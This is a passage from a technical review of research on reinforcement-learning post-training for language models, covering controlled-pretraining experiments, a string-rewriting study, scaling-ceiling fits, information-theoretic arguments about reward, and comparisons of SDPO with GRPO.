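The ProRL project at the chipmaker NVIDIA tried longer training. According to Khatri and colleagues, it trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks, using 16,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour), and found solution strategies that the base model lacked. But NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that after thousands of steps the gains shrank and performance sometimes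 got worse.

Researchers can also invent a task that no web page can have covered. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model made-up functions that transform strings of letters. For example, f might reverse a string and g might double its last letter, so g(f(abc)) would be cbaa. Once the model knew the individual functions, the researchers rewarded it for predicting the results of combinations. It learned to handle combinations it had never seen, including ones of more than two functions. The skill carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data did not produce these abilities.

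In a blog post on the work, Yuan and colleagues add that a model rewarded only for applying single functions did not learn to combine them. They also argue that studies which find no widening at large k used tasks the models could already do well, which left little room for improvement. This is a reasonable criticism of the mathematics results, but it cannot explain why the trained model's coverage shrank on Minerva.

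Other experiments also show that models have to practise combining skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), reward training on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%, but the models usually failed problems that needed two skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while practising individual skills helped much less with combined tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second needs the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.73% on these chains after this training, compared with 46.42% after reward training on ordinary problems.

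How easily models learn to combine skills also depends on the form of the combination. Park, Kaur and Arora studied this in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Models trained with reward learned to reuse familiar sub-calculations in larger puzzles and in arrangements they had not seen. They learned solutions that split the work evenly between parts before they learned long, lopsided ones, and they continued to struggle with some of the lopsided ones.

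*Select and Improve* (2026) contradicts Yuan and colleagues. It rewarded models for solving chains of three to five algebra problems. Models that had earlier seen some two-part examples improved a lot, but models that knew only the individual steps did not improve at all. The results may differ because the model in the string experiment had already seen many other kinds of composition in its pretraining text. To check that, an experimenter has to control the pretraining as well.

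### Problems at the edge of what a model can do

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (December 2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, did control it. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated arithmetic stories, each needing 2 to 10 operations. They then applied GRPO with problems from one of four difficulty ranges. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right.

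On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reward training improved pass@1 but never pass@128, whatever problems the model was trained on. Yue and colleagues had found the same pattern. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42% when the model was trained on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve. Training on problems that were much too easy or much too hard brought no such gain.

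Both sides could therefore be right about their own experiments. Reward adds little on tasks that pretraining has already covered, and it cannot begin to improve a model on tasks where the model never succeeds. Zhang and colleagues recommend training on problems that a model fails on one attempt but solves within many, and selecting problems again as the model improves. Even the strict version allows such a curriculum if a program selects the problems using the model's own scores.

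A second experiment tested how much of a setting a model must see in pretraining before reward can extend a skill to it. The researchers pretrained models on long problems in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, and varying amounts of two-operation problems in another, such as teachers in a school. They then rewarded the models for solving problems of up to 20 operations in both settings. Reward training failed to extend the skill to the second setting when that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. At 1%, reward training succeeded even on the longest problems, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%.

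So training with reward could produce long solutions in an unfamiliar setting, but only if it started from some very simple examples. A defender of the broad version can reply that the amount was tiny and that an agent might collect such examples for itself, but a critic can still object that if reward works only with that 1% of the data, it is not the only essential ingredient.

Zhang and colleagues also divided a fixed computing budget between reward training and mid-training, which is further next-token training on problems close to those used for reward. A mixture beat reward alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Giving most of the budget to reward training worked best on those problems, while a small share was enough on slightly easier ones. Because the budget was fixed, this shows that the two kinds of training work well together, but not that reward alone would have levelled off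 at a lower score given more computing.

### An experiment in which every step can be checked

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, designed the clearest test so far. Like Zhang and colleagues, they controlled the pretraining, but they could also identify each shortcut a model invented. They used an artificial language with 20 letters. Each letter has one to three replacement strings, and no two letters share a string. For example, q can become nd, s can become iq, and a can become qs. Each step either expands a letter into one of its strings or contracts a string back into its letter.

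The researchers pretrained a small network on random sequences of legal steps. They then asked it to contract a long string to a single letter. For instance, ndiq becomes qiq, then qs, then a. The reward was 1 if the output had the right format and ended in the target letter, whether or not the steps in between were legal.

The network could write at most 256 tokens. At difficulty level 1, an ordinary solution fits within that limit. At level 2, the shortest ordinary solution is one step too long, and each further level adds another step, so the network has to find shortcuts from level 2 up. Training used levels 1 to 3, and the test used 16 new problems at each of the five levels. The network's results before any reward training were as follows.

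| Attempts allowed | All levels | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11.25% | 50% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 256 | 13.75% | 50% | 12.5% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 17.5% | 62.5% | 18.75% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% |

Before GRPO, the network failed all 16,384 attempts at level 4 (1,024 at each of 16 problems) and as many at level 5. Its average success rate at each level was therefore below about 1 in 5,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, 16 attempts would solve a problem at most about 0.3% of the time. After GRPO, the network could reliably solve problems at both levels within 16 attempts, although it had never trained on either, so in practical terms it had gained an ability.

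#### What the network learned

Because the rules are known, a program can classify every step. Some of the network's new steps were macro contractions, which combine several successive contractions into one step. For example, if ae contracts to c, and bc contracts to a, the network can go straight from bae to a. Others were parallel contractions, which do separate contractions in the same step. The rest were illegal steps, which Abdulsalam and colleagues call spurious.

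Early in reward training, the network mainly got better at ordinary contractions. Macro contractions began to spread at around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered ordinary ones by about iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions came later. By the end, the network had built up a stock of methods, much as a mathematician turns long arguments into lemmas, and most of its macro contractions were reused from earlier in training.

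#### The control

Rejection fine-tuning, the control, improved the network faster than GRPO at first, but it levelled off while GRPO kept improving. The gap was widest on the hardest problems. The control fell behind even though it explored plenty of new kinds of step, but many of those steps were illegal.

The formula for GRPO explains the difference. Suppose n of the G answers in a group succeed, and a certain kind of step appears in k<sup>+</sup> of the successes and k<sup>−</sup> of the failures. Ignoring clipping and the penalty D, GRPO makes the step more common if

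k<sup>+</sup>/n − k<sup>−</sup>/(G − n)

is positive, and rarer if it is negative. If 4 of 16 answers succeed, and an illegal step appears in 2 of the successes and 9 of the failures, the result is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so GRPO discourages it. Rejection fine-tuning never sees the 9 failures and copies the illegal step from the 2 successes. The network therefore gained something from reward that it could not get by imitating its own successes, at least with small groups of answers. With unlimited samples and very small updates, the two methods would push the network in the same direction.

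#### What pretraining had to supply

At each step of pretraining, the researchers multiplied the odds of choosing a contraction by a weight. If a string allows three expansions and one contraction, all equally likely before weighting, a weight of 1 gives the contraction a probability of 1/4 and a weight of 4 gives it 4/7. Higher weights made contractions more common and more likely to follow one another.

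Networks pretrained with a low weight never reliably developed macro or parallel contractions. To find out why, Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained another network on data with as many contractions as a weight of 2 produces, but fewer in a row. It did about as badly as the network with a weight of 1. The pretraining data therefore had to contain sequences of contractions, not just many contractions.

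This result is awkward for both sides. The pretraining data contained no human text or solved problems, only random legal steps that an agent could produce by playing with the rules. That fits the broad version quite well. But purely random play was not enough, and the researchers had to bias it towards the skill they wanted. A defender of the broad version would have to show that an agent can work out for itself how to practise usefully.

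A level-5 problem uses the same rules as a level-1 problem and is hard mainly because the answer has to be short, so the network may only have learned to write shorter solutions. An experimenter could test this by giving the pretrained network a much longer limit. If it then solved level-5 problems, reward would have taught it to write shorter solutions with a skill it already had, which is useful but less surprising than learning a new skill.

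#### The same test on a larger model

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model with 4 billion parameters. The task was to simplify logical circuits by removing one gate at a time, with a limit of 128 tokens. They replaced the gates' names with meaningless symbols so the model could not recall the rules from pretraining. They then taught it single steps by example.

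After those examples, the model solved 39 of the 40 circuits that fitted within the limit, but hardly any of the harder ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of the four harder levels, respectively, within 16 attempts. Each of these solutions used a valid shortcut. For example, XOR is true only when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so Y XOR Y is always false, and X XOR (Y XOR Y) reduces to X.

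The model correctly used the two shortcuts required in training on all 42 test circuits where they applied, with new variable names each time. It also used a related shortcut that training had never required on 7 of 9 circuits. But it never used a shortcut with a different structure, which simplifies "(X and Y) or X" to X, on any of the 11 circuits where it applied. Reward therefore extended the skill only to a closely related shortcut. Qwen3-4B had also learned about logic from human text, and hiding the names does not remove that knowledge. The small network provides stronger evidence because its whole history is known.

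### What a fitted ceiling can show

A result at one budget may only reflect how long the experimenter trained, so researchers try to estimate where performance will level off. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this and fitted the curve

R<sub>C</sub> = R<sub>0</sub> + (A − R<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub>/C)<sup>B</sup>)

Here R<sub>C</sub> is the share of attempts that succeed after reward training with computing power C, and R<sub>0</sub> is the share at the start. A is the ceiling on R<sub>C</sub>, C<sub>mid</sub> is the computing power at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose R<sub>0</sub> is 0.25, A is 0.61, C<sub>mid</sub> is 4,000 GPU-hours and B is 2. The success rate reaches 0.43 after 4,000 GPU-hours and 0.59 after 16,000. Continuing to 64,000 adds only 0.02.

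Such curves can forecast a single run well. Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. Three repeats of the same training recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other. An experimenter can use the method to compare two recipes without running both to the end.

However, the fitted ceiling depends on the training recipe and is not a limit on reward in general. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. That increase is several times the margin of error, and it came from an engineering detail unrelated to the theory of intelligence. Larger batches, longer answers and a larger model also raised the ceiling. The larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the computing power for reward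 training.

The curve also describes only average success on problems from the same collection as the training problems, not pass@k or performance on new kinds of goal. It may miss changes that come late. In the rewrite experiment, macro contractions began to spread only after about 5,000 iterations, and a curve fitted before then might have underestimated the ceiling.

To learn whether pretraining sets the ceiling, an experimenter should pretrain networks of the same size on different amounts of data and fit a separate curve for each. Comparing a small model with a large one is not enough, because the large one has more capacity as well as more pretraining. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, by Tan, Geng and colleagues, covers models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters in one family. Its results are useful for forecasting but do not separate the effect of capacity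 from that of pretraining.

#### The price of improvement

In November 2025, Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compared how much a model improves with more compute for reward training and with more compute for inference, when the trained model answers questions. In OpenAI's charts for its o1 model, 100 times as much inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reward training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much reward training. This fits a later chart, in which the score rose from about 26% to 88% as reward training increased 10,000-fold from the start of o1's training to the end of o3's.

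Ord links this to how little information a reward carries compared with next-token prediction. He estimates that an improvement as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need about a million times more reward training. The early gains were cheap because developers had started with so little reward training. Once reward training costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase in it multiplies the total cost of training by 5.5. Grok 4 appears to have already reached that point, based on a chart from its developer, xAI.

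Ord's estimate rests on a few published charts, mostly from one company and one mathematics contest, and it assumes that training recipes stay about as efficient as they were. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning beyond GPT-5 before cheap scaling ended. The estimate is also about price, and the 2021 paper made no claims about price. It gives reason to doubt that reward training at fixed efficiency can go far on computing power alone, but it does not show that there is a limit to what reward can achieve.

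Ord also points out that reward training helps models make good use of much longer reasoning. In one comparison of two Claude models, the reasoning model used about 30 times as many tokens, and most of its gain came from the extra length. Experimenters should therefore compare models at equal numbers of tokens as well as attempts. Otherwise they may attribute gains from longer reasoning to a new method of reasoning.

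The compute needed for training depends partly on how many attempts the model makes at each problem. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing a success, and a group of 512 has a 40% chance. NVIDIA turned to larger groups after ProRL levelled off. *IsoCompute Playbook*, a 2026 conference paper, found that the best number of attempts per problem grows with the compute budget and then levels off. Extra attempts make the model more reliable on easy problems, and on hard ones they widen the range of problems it can solve. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' view that the effect of reward depends on how hard the problems are for the model.

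### Bringing reward into pretraining

Developers usually add reward after pretraining, but they do not have to. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, rewarded a model for thinking while it read ordinary text. Before predicting the next token x, the model writes a short thought c. Its reward is

r = log p(x | text so far, c) − log p̄(x | text so far)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token after the thought, and p̄ is the probability given by a slightly older copy of the model that does not write one. If a thought raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is log 2.5, or about 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the reward is −0.69. The model updates only through the tokens of its thoughts, so it learns to write thoughts that help it predict.

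The researchers applied this method to a base model with 1.7 billion parameters and compared the result with ordinary next-token training on the same text. The table shows average scores on mathematics and science tests.

| Training | Before further training | After the same further training |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.32 | 39.34 |
| More next-token training | 30.85 | 39.90 |
| RLP | 36.03 | 42.51 |

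RLP uses more computing power per token because the model has to write out its thoughts. To equalise computing power, Hatamizadeh and colleagues also gave the next-token model 35 times as much data, and RLP still did better. On a 12-billion-parameter model, RLP raised the average score from 42.81% to 61.32%, although the score on one mathematics contest fell from 70.63% to 57.19% before further training.

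RLP shows that reward can be useful well before the final stage of training and can be given at any point in a text, without a checker or an answer key. But it gives little support to either version of the learning claim. Each reward depends on the next token of a document, and people wrote most of the documents, so the training still uses human data, through the reward instead of as examples. The model had also already been through ordinary pretraining. A model with random parameters would write meaningless thoughts, and nobody has shown that it could learn to improve them this way.

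### Which results would favour each view

The rewrite experiment would be a good way to distinguish between the views, because small networks need little compute and every step can be checked. An experimenter could prepare four identical networks in different ways. The first would start with random parameters. The second would learn to predict the results of its own random steps, and could choose what to practise. The third would learn from sequences that the experimenter had biased towards contractions, as in the original study. The fourth would learn from complete solutions, including shortcuts, as a stand-in for human examples.

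All four would then train on the same reward, with an automatic curriculum that begins with strings one step from the target. The experimenter would increase the budget tenfold at a time until every score stopped rising, counting the computing power used in both pretraining and the reward stage. Finally, the experimenter would measure pass@1 and pass@1,024 on unseen problems, excluding illegal solutions.

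| View | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Strict version | The network with random parameters reaches the same ceiling as the others, however slowly |
| Broad version | The network that practised by itself reaches the ceiling of the one that saw complete solutions, while the random one may not |
| Other teaching signals are needed | The network that saw complete solutions stays ahead at every budget, and the others stop improving |
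| Built-in structure is needed | All four level off early, but adding a hand-built component for combining steps raises the ceiling |
| Open-ended search is needed | Pass@1,024 falls as reward training continues, and a search that keeps looking for new steps without a target solves more problems |

The experiment doesn't test vector reward, because the task has one unchanging goal. It also wouldn't show how far the result applies to natural language, where a shortcut may depend on facts about the world that practice with the rules could not supply. The third network is a check on the set-up. If it failed to develop the macro contractions that the original network developed, the experimenter should suspect a fault in the training before drawing conclusions from the other three.

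## Measuring what a richer signal adds to reward

In most of the language-model experiments described so far, the learner receives only a score for whether its answer was right. A programmer whose code fails usually gets much more information, such as the line that crashed and the input that caused the crash. If reward training is slow because a score carries so little information, richer feedback should speed it up and might also improve the best performance the learner can reach. Several groups tested this in 2026. The first results strongly favoured rich feedback, but later tests on unseen problems mostly did not.

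### How much one attempt can teach

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an attempt passes with probability p, its result carries on average

H(p) = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)

bits.

| Chance of passing | Bits per attempt | Attempts needed for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 2 |
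| 1 in 100 | 0.081 | 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 88 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00018 | about 5,500 |

A learner that nearly always fails learns very little from another failure. If its chance of passing is one in a thousand, the rare pass gives it about 10 bits of information.

Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the information in reward with that in pretraining text. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Accounting for how common each token is reduces this to about 11, and late in pretraining the model predicts text so well that each token adds only about 3. A text of 10,000 tokens can then provide about 30,000 bits. An attempt of the same length at a pass-or-fail problem provides at most 1 bit, or 0.011 if one attempt in a thousand passes, so pretraining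 provides between 30,000 and 2.6 million times as much information. This gap grows with the length of the task, and Ord guesses that an AI agent working at the limit of its ability already writes about a million tokens per attempt.

As a check on the figure of 3 bits, Ord notes that GPT-4 had roughly 10<sup>12</sup> parameters, or about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits of storage, and trained on roughly 10<sup>13</sup> tokens. That is about 3 bits of storage per token. The check is weak, because a model may fill only part of its storage.

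The gap is widest for an untrained model. Suppose one has to complete "The capital of France is" by choosing at random among 100,000 tokens. Pretraining supplies the right token at once, which provides about 17 bits of information. With only a right-or-wrong reward, the model would need about 100,000 guesses on average to find it. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a one-person experiment, shows the same pattern on a small scale. A small network had to memorise one value out of N. When training supplied the answer, the network needed 2 episodes regardless of N. With a right-or-wrong reward, it needed 19 episodes for 10 values, 129 for 100 and 599 for 500.

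If this argument is right, reward alone can improve a skill that the learner already shows fairly often, but it cannot teach a large body of knowledge, such as a language, with a realistic amount of training. Ord also predicts that reward training will improve the skills developers choose to train and produce fewer unplanned abilities than pretraining did. A forecaster could check this prediction by testing successive models on subjects their developers had not targeted.

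Designers can close part of the gap between reward and a richer signal by choosing problems that the learner solves about half the time. Self-play does this automatically, because the opponent is always about as good as the learner. But a pass-or-fail result still provides at most one bit of information, however long the attempt.

### Why reward training is faster than the count suggests

In practice, reward training often improves a pretrained model greatly within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within ten. According to one reply to Ord, his count is right but the bits are not equally useful. Most of the 30,000 bits in a text concern wording and other details irrelevant to a given task, while the single bit from a reward concerns success at that task. Even on this view, reward could not teach a language from scratch, because that takes far too many bits. The two sides therefore disagree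 only about how much reward can improve a model that already knows a lot.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) strongly supports the reply. It used GRPO, the group-based reward method, to train a language model with 7 billion parameters by changing only 13 numbers (26 bytes). The model reached 91% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Training on worked examples with an update this small barely improved on the original model.

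The 26-byte update contains 208 bits. If each training step covers 64 problems with 16 attempts at each, ten steps produce 10,240 results, which could carry about 50 times as much information as the update needs, so fast gains are not surprising. But 208 bits are hardly enough to encode a method for doing arithmetic, so the update must mostly have selected among abilities the model already had. The result supports both the reply and the view that reward sharpens existing abilities.

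Some of the other facts that each side cites fit its case less well. Ord attributes the narrowness of DeepMind's game-playing agents to the lack of information in reward. But AlphaZero was narrow even though its network received a target from its search at every position. Training on a single game is a simpler explanation. The reply cites the finding that models gain less from copying their own correct answers than from reward, although copying supplies a target for every token. But in the string-rewriting experiment, copying fell behind simply because it made no use of failed attempts.

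The pass rate also doesn't measure how much a learner can gain from reward training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two saved copies of the language model OLMo-2 from different points in its training. Both solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems, so an attempt by either carried the same number of bits. After the same reward training, the best run from one copy reached 8.5% and the best run from the other 55%.

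They also assigned rewards at random, so the rewards gave no information about which answers were correct. Early in pretraining, even true rewards brought little improvement. Later in pretraining, true rewards raised scores but random ones hardly did. Once mid-training on more task-focused text had begun, random rewards could raise scores too. In one comparison, they trained two copies of the model on the same answers with the same random rewards. One copy came from the end of pretraining and the other from early in mid-training. Over 16 runs, the earlier copy gained 2.9 percentage points on average and the later one gained 13.7.

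Some single runs gained far more, but picking the best run by its score uses knowledge of the right answers. The averages are fairer evidence, and they show that a higher score after reward training does not prove that the system learned anything from the reward.

### How to match the two arms

The basic experiment trains two copies of the same model on the same problems with the same amount of compute. One copy receives only a score, while the other also receives a message about what went wrong. The experimenter then tests both without feedback on problems neither has seen, and records how much compute each needed to reach a set score and where each stopped improving.

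Three further arms would make the result much easier to interpret.

| Arm | What the learner receives | Why include it |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Pass or fail | It is the baseline |
| Graded score | The share of tests passed | A more detailed number may be enough |
| Feedback | Pass or fail, and a message about this attempt | It measures the effect of rich feedback |
| Mismatched feedback | Pass or fail, and a message about a different problem | If it works equally well, the content of the message did not matter |
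| Random score | The result of a coin toss | It shows how much training improves the model without any information |

The graded arm matters because pass-or-fail may be an unusually poor score. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions using a search tool. An all-or-nothing reward did worse than two rewards that gave partial credit, even on the all-or-nothing measure. But a learner may not be able to use the extra bits in a more detailed score. In the memorising experiment, the network that earned more for closer guesses took 7,004 episodes to learn one value out of 10, and had not learned one out of 100 after 10,000 episodes.

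GRPO needs several attempts at each problem, while some feedback methods need only one, so with equal computing power they may train on different numbers of problems. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) gave both kinds of method the same number of attempts, so GRPO trained on only an eighth as many problems. The feedback methods scored about 8 percentage points higher. But that lead amounts to only two or three of the 30 test problems, and some of it may come from training on a greater variety of problems. The feedback methods' scores also tended to peak and then fall, so testing only the final model may underestimate them. For both kinds of method, experimenters should use a separate set of problems to choose which version of the model to test.

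### Turning an error message into an update

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), the best-known method for learning from such messages. SDPO uses one model as both student and teacher.

1. The model writes several answers to a problem.
2. The environment runs each answer and returns the result, such as an error message. If another answer in the group passed, SDPO adds it as a sample solution.
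3. With this feedback in its prompt, the same model goes through its original answer again and computes how probable it would now make each token. It does not write a new answer.
4. Training moves the model's probabilities without the feedback towards its probabilities with the feedback.

Let x be the problem, f the feedback, y<sub>t</sub> the token at position t, and y<sub><t</sub> the tokens before it. For each possible token, the advantage is

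A<sub>t</sub> = log [π(y<sub>t</sub> | x, f, y<sub><t</sub>) / π(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub><t</sub>)]

where π is the probability that the model assigns. In one example, a user asks for the numbers from 1 to n, the model writes a program that includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose the model had given the "+ 1" that causes the mistake a probability of 0.9, and gives it 0.1 after the feedback. The advantage of that token is log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, while tokens that the feedback does not affect have an advantage near zero. GRPO would have discouraged every token in the program equally.

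#### The first results

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6. SDPO raised its accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers.

The gain could come from SDPO's richer feedback, its token-by-token credit assignment, or both. To separate them, the researchers averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, giving every token the same advantage, as in GRPO. This version did worse than full SDPO but still beat GRPO. They also varied the feedback. After 60 steps, the model reached 39.9% with error messages and test results alone, 42.6% with its own correct solutions alone, and 48.3% with both. The correct solutions, which SDPO identifies using the score, therefore helped at least as much as the error messages and test results.

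SDPO did better than GRPO even when the environment returned only a score. On science questions and tool-use tasks, it averaged 70.2% against GRPO's 66.6% by using correct answers as feedback on wrong ones. Both methods had the same pass-or-fail results to learn from. The number of bits in a score limits how much any method can learn from it, and GRPO evidently learned much less than that limit allows.

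Unlike GRPO, SDPO can learn from error messages before any attempt succeeds. On nine problems that the model almost never solved, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a conversation in which the model kept receiving feedback without being trained. SDPO solved one problem after 321 attempts, while neither alternative solved it in 2,750. This is direct evidence that feedback can make a solution practical to find. However, it comes from very few problems, which the researchers chose because at least one of the methods solved them.

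### What happened on unseen problems

The programming result has a serious weakness. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that the experiment used the same 131 problems for training and evaluation. Training used half of each problem's tests and evaluation used all of them, so the final score shows whether the programs pass new tests, not whether the model can solve new problems.

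In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with separate sets of problems. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on unseen problems after 200 steps, averaged over four runs.

| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 |

The replication also reproduced the original result, with SDPO ahead on the training problems after 80 steps, when Hübotter and colleagues had compared the methods. But on both Qwen models, GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps. By step 200, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 50.9% with GRPO and 48.9% with SDPO on the tests used in training. SDPO's lead at step 80 on these models therefore reflected faster early learning rather than a higher final score. On the Olmo model, SDPO stayed ahead on the training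 problems but did much worse on new ones.

The science and tool-use results changed in a similar way. With Qwen3-8B, the two methods averaged almost the same in the subject used for training, 66.1% for SDPO and 67.0% for GRPO. But training on one science with SDPO lowered the model's average in the other subjects by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it slightly.

#### Why the teacher misleads

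Kim and colleagues traced much of the problem to how the teacher writes. On 100 mathematics problems, a model working without the solution averaged about 13,000 tokens per answer, including 182.5 expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "perhaps". With the full solution in its prompt, it averaged about 1,900 tokens and 8.8 such expressions. A model given the solution doesn't need to check its work, so a student trained to copy its answers learns to check less.

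They tested this by training a model on 800 correct answers it had written unaided and, separately, on 800 correct answers written with the solution in view. Its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 54.8% to 51.0% with the first set and to 20.2% with the second. When they penalised expressions of doubt during ordinary GRPO training, performance also fell, but by less than with SDPO. So the loss of doubt is probably one cause of SDPO's drop in performance, but not the only one.

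The variety of training problems also matters. SDPO improved quickly on sets of up to 128 training problems, but with 512 it fell behind GRPO even on the problems it was trained on. The short, confident answers that work well on a few familiar problems work badly across many different ones.

There is also a mathematical way to see what goes wrong. Let R(y) be 1 if answer y is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An ideal teacher would assign each answer the probability

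π*(y) = π(y) e<sup>R(y)/β</sup> / Z

where β > 0 sets how strongly it favours correct answers and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then log(π/π*) = log Z − R/β, in which only the reward differs between answers. Adhinarta and colleagues prove that a small step towards such a teacher goes in exactly the same direction as a step that raises expected reward. So if SDPO's teacher were close to ideal, its updates would point roughly the same way as reward learning.

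Adhinarta and colleagues compared each method's update with the update that would most improve reward on unseen programming problems. A similarity of 1 means that the two point the same way, and a negative value means that they partly oppose each other. On Qwen3-8B, GRPO's similarity was 0.121 and SDPO's was −0.167. SDPO's updates were almost identical from run to run, while GRPO's were noisy, so rich feedback did provide the steadier signal its supporters had promised. But the signal's direction did not help with new problems. Ord's critics similarly say that many of the bits in pretraining concern something other than the task.

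A related method, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), shows why the arm with mismatched feedback is worth including. In OPSD, the teacher receives a reference solution to a mathematics problem. When Adhinarta and colleagues replaced that solution with one to a different problem, Qwen3-8B averaged 65.1% on three mathematics contests. It averaged 65.0% with the right solution, 65.3% with no solution and 63.1% before training, so the small gain did not depend on the content of the solution.

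*STEPS* (2026) also tried more than a dozen configurations of SDPO and a variant on long mathematics problems, and found that validation scores got worse. The evidence conflicts on whether models trained with SDPO keep their earlier abilities. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO preserved slightly more of them than GRPO, while Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found that SDPO caused more forgetting when a model was trained on one task after another.

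These failures are strong evidence against SDPO as a general replacement for reward. But SDPO is only one way of using feedback, so the information in an error message could still be useful for learning to solve new problems.

### Critiques from a stronger model

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with written critiques and then tested it without them. During training, the model answered a problem, read a critique and tried again. The researchers tested two ways to improve its first attempts. One trained the model to produce its revised answer straight away, and the other trained it to predict the critique.

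The first method subtracts the average reward for first attempts from the reward for each revised answer. Suppose 20% of first attempts succeed and every revision does. Each revision then gets an advantage of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the model learns to produce the revised answer without help. GRPO would compare the revisions with each other, giving each an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0, so the model would learn nothing from them.

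| Test | Before training | GRPO | Learning from revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path, a route puzzle | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, mathematics problems | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

The gains are very large on the puzzles but modest on mathematics. Song and colleagues suggest that feedback helps most when the test problems closely resemble the training problems, which fits the later findings about SDPO. On a third puzzle, both methods reached about 98%, while GRPO reached 12.5%. But GRPO reached 95% on the same puzzle when it trained on critiques and second attempts together, so most of that gap did not depend on the new methods.

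To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, the researchers replaced each one with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. Learning from revisions then worked much less well, so the learner did benefit from the explanations. However, the critiques came from Qwen3-235B, which has about thirty times as many parameters as the learner. Some of the gain may come from knowledge passed from the larger model to the smaller one. A matched experiment should count the larger model's compute in the feedback arm's budget.

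### Predicting the environment's response

Training a model to predict feedback may be a better use of that feedback than training it to imitate a teacher who has seen it. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on customer-service tasks and on coding tasks that involve several apps. Their method, SELF, combines self-distillation with training the model to predict how the environment will respond to each of its actions. It uses no reward and no outside teacher.

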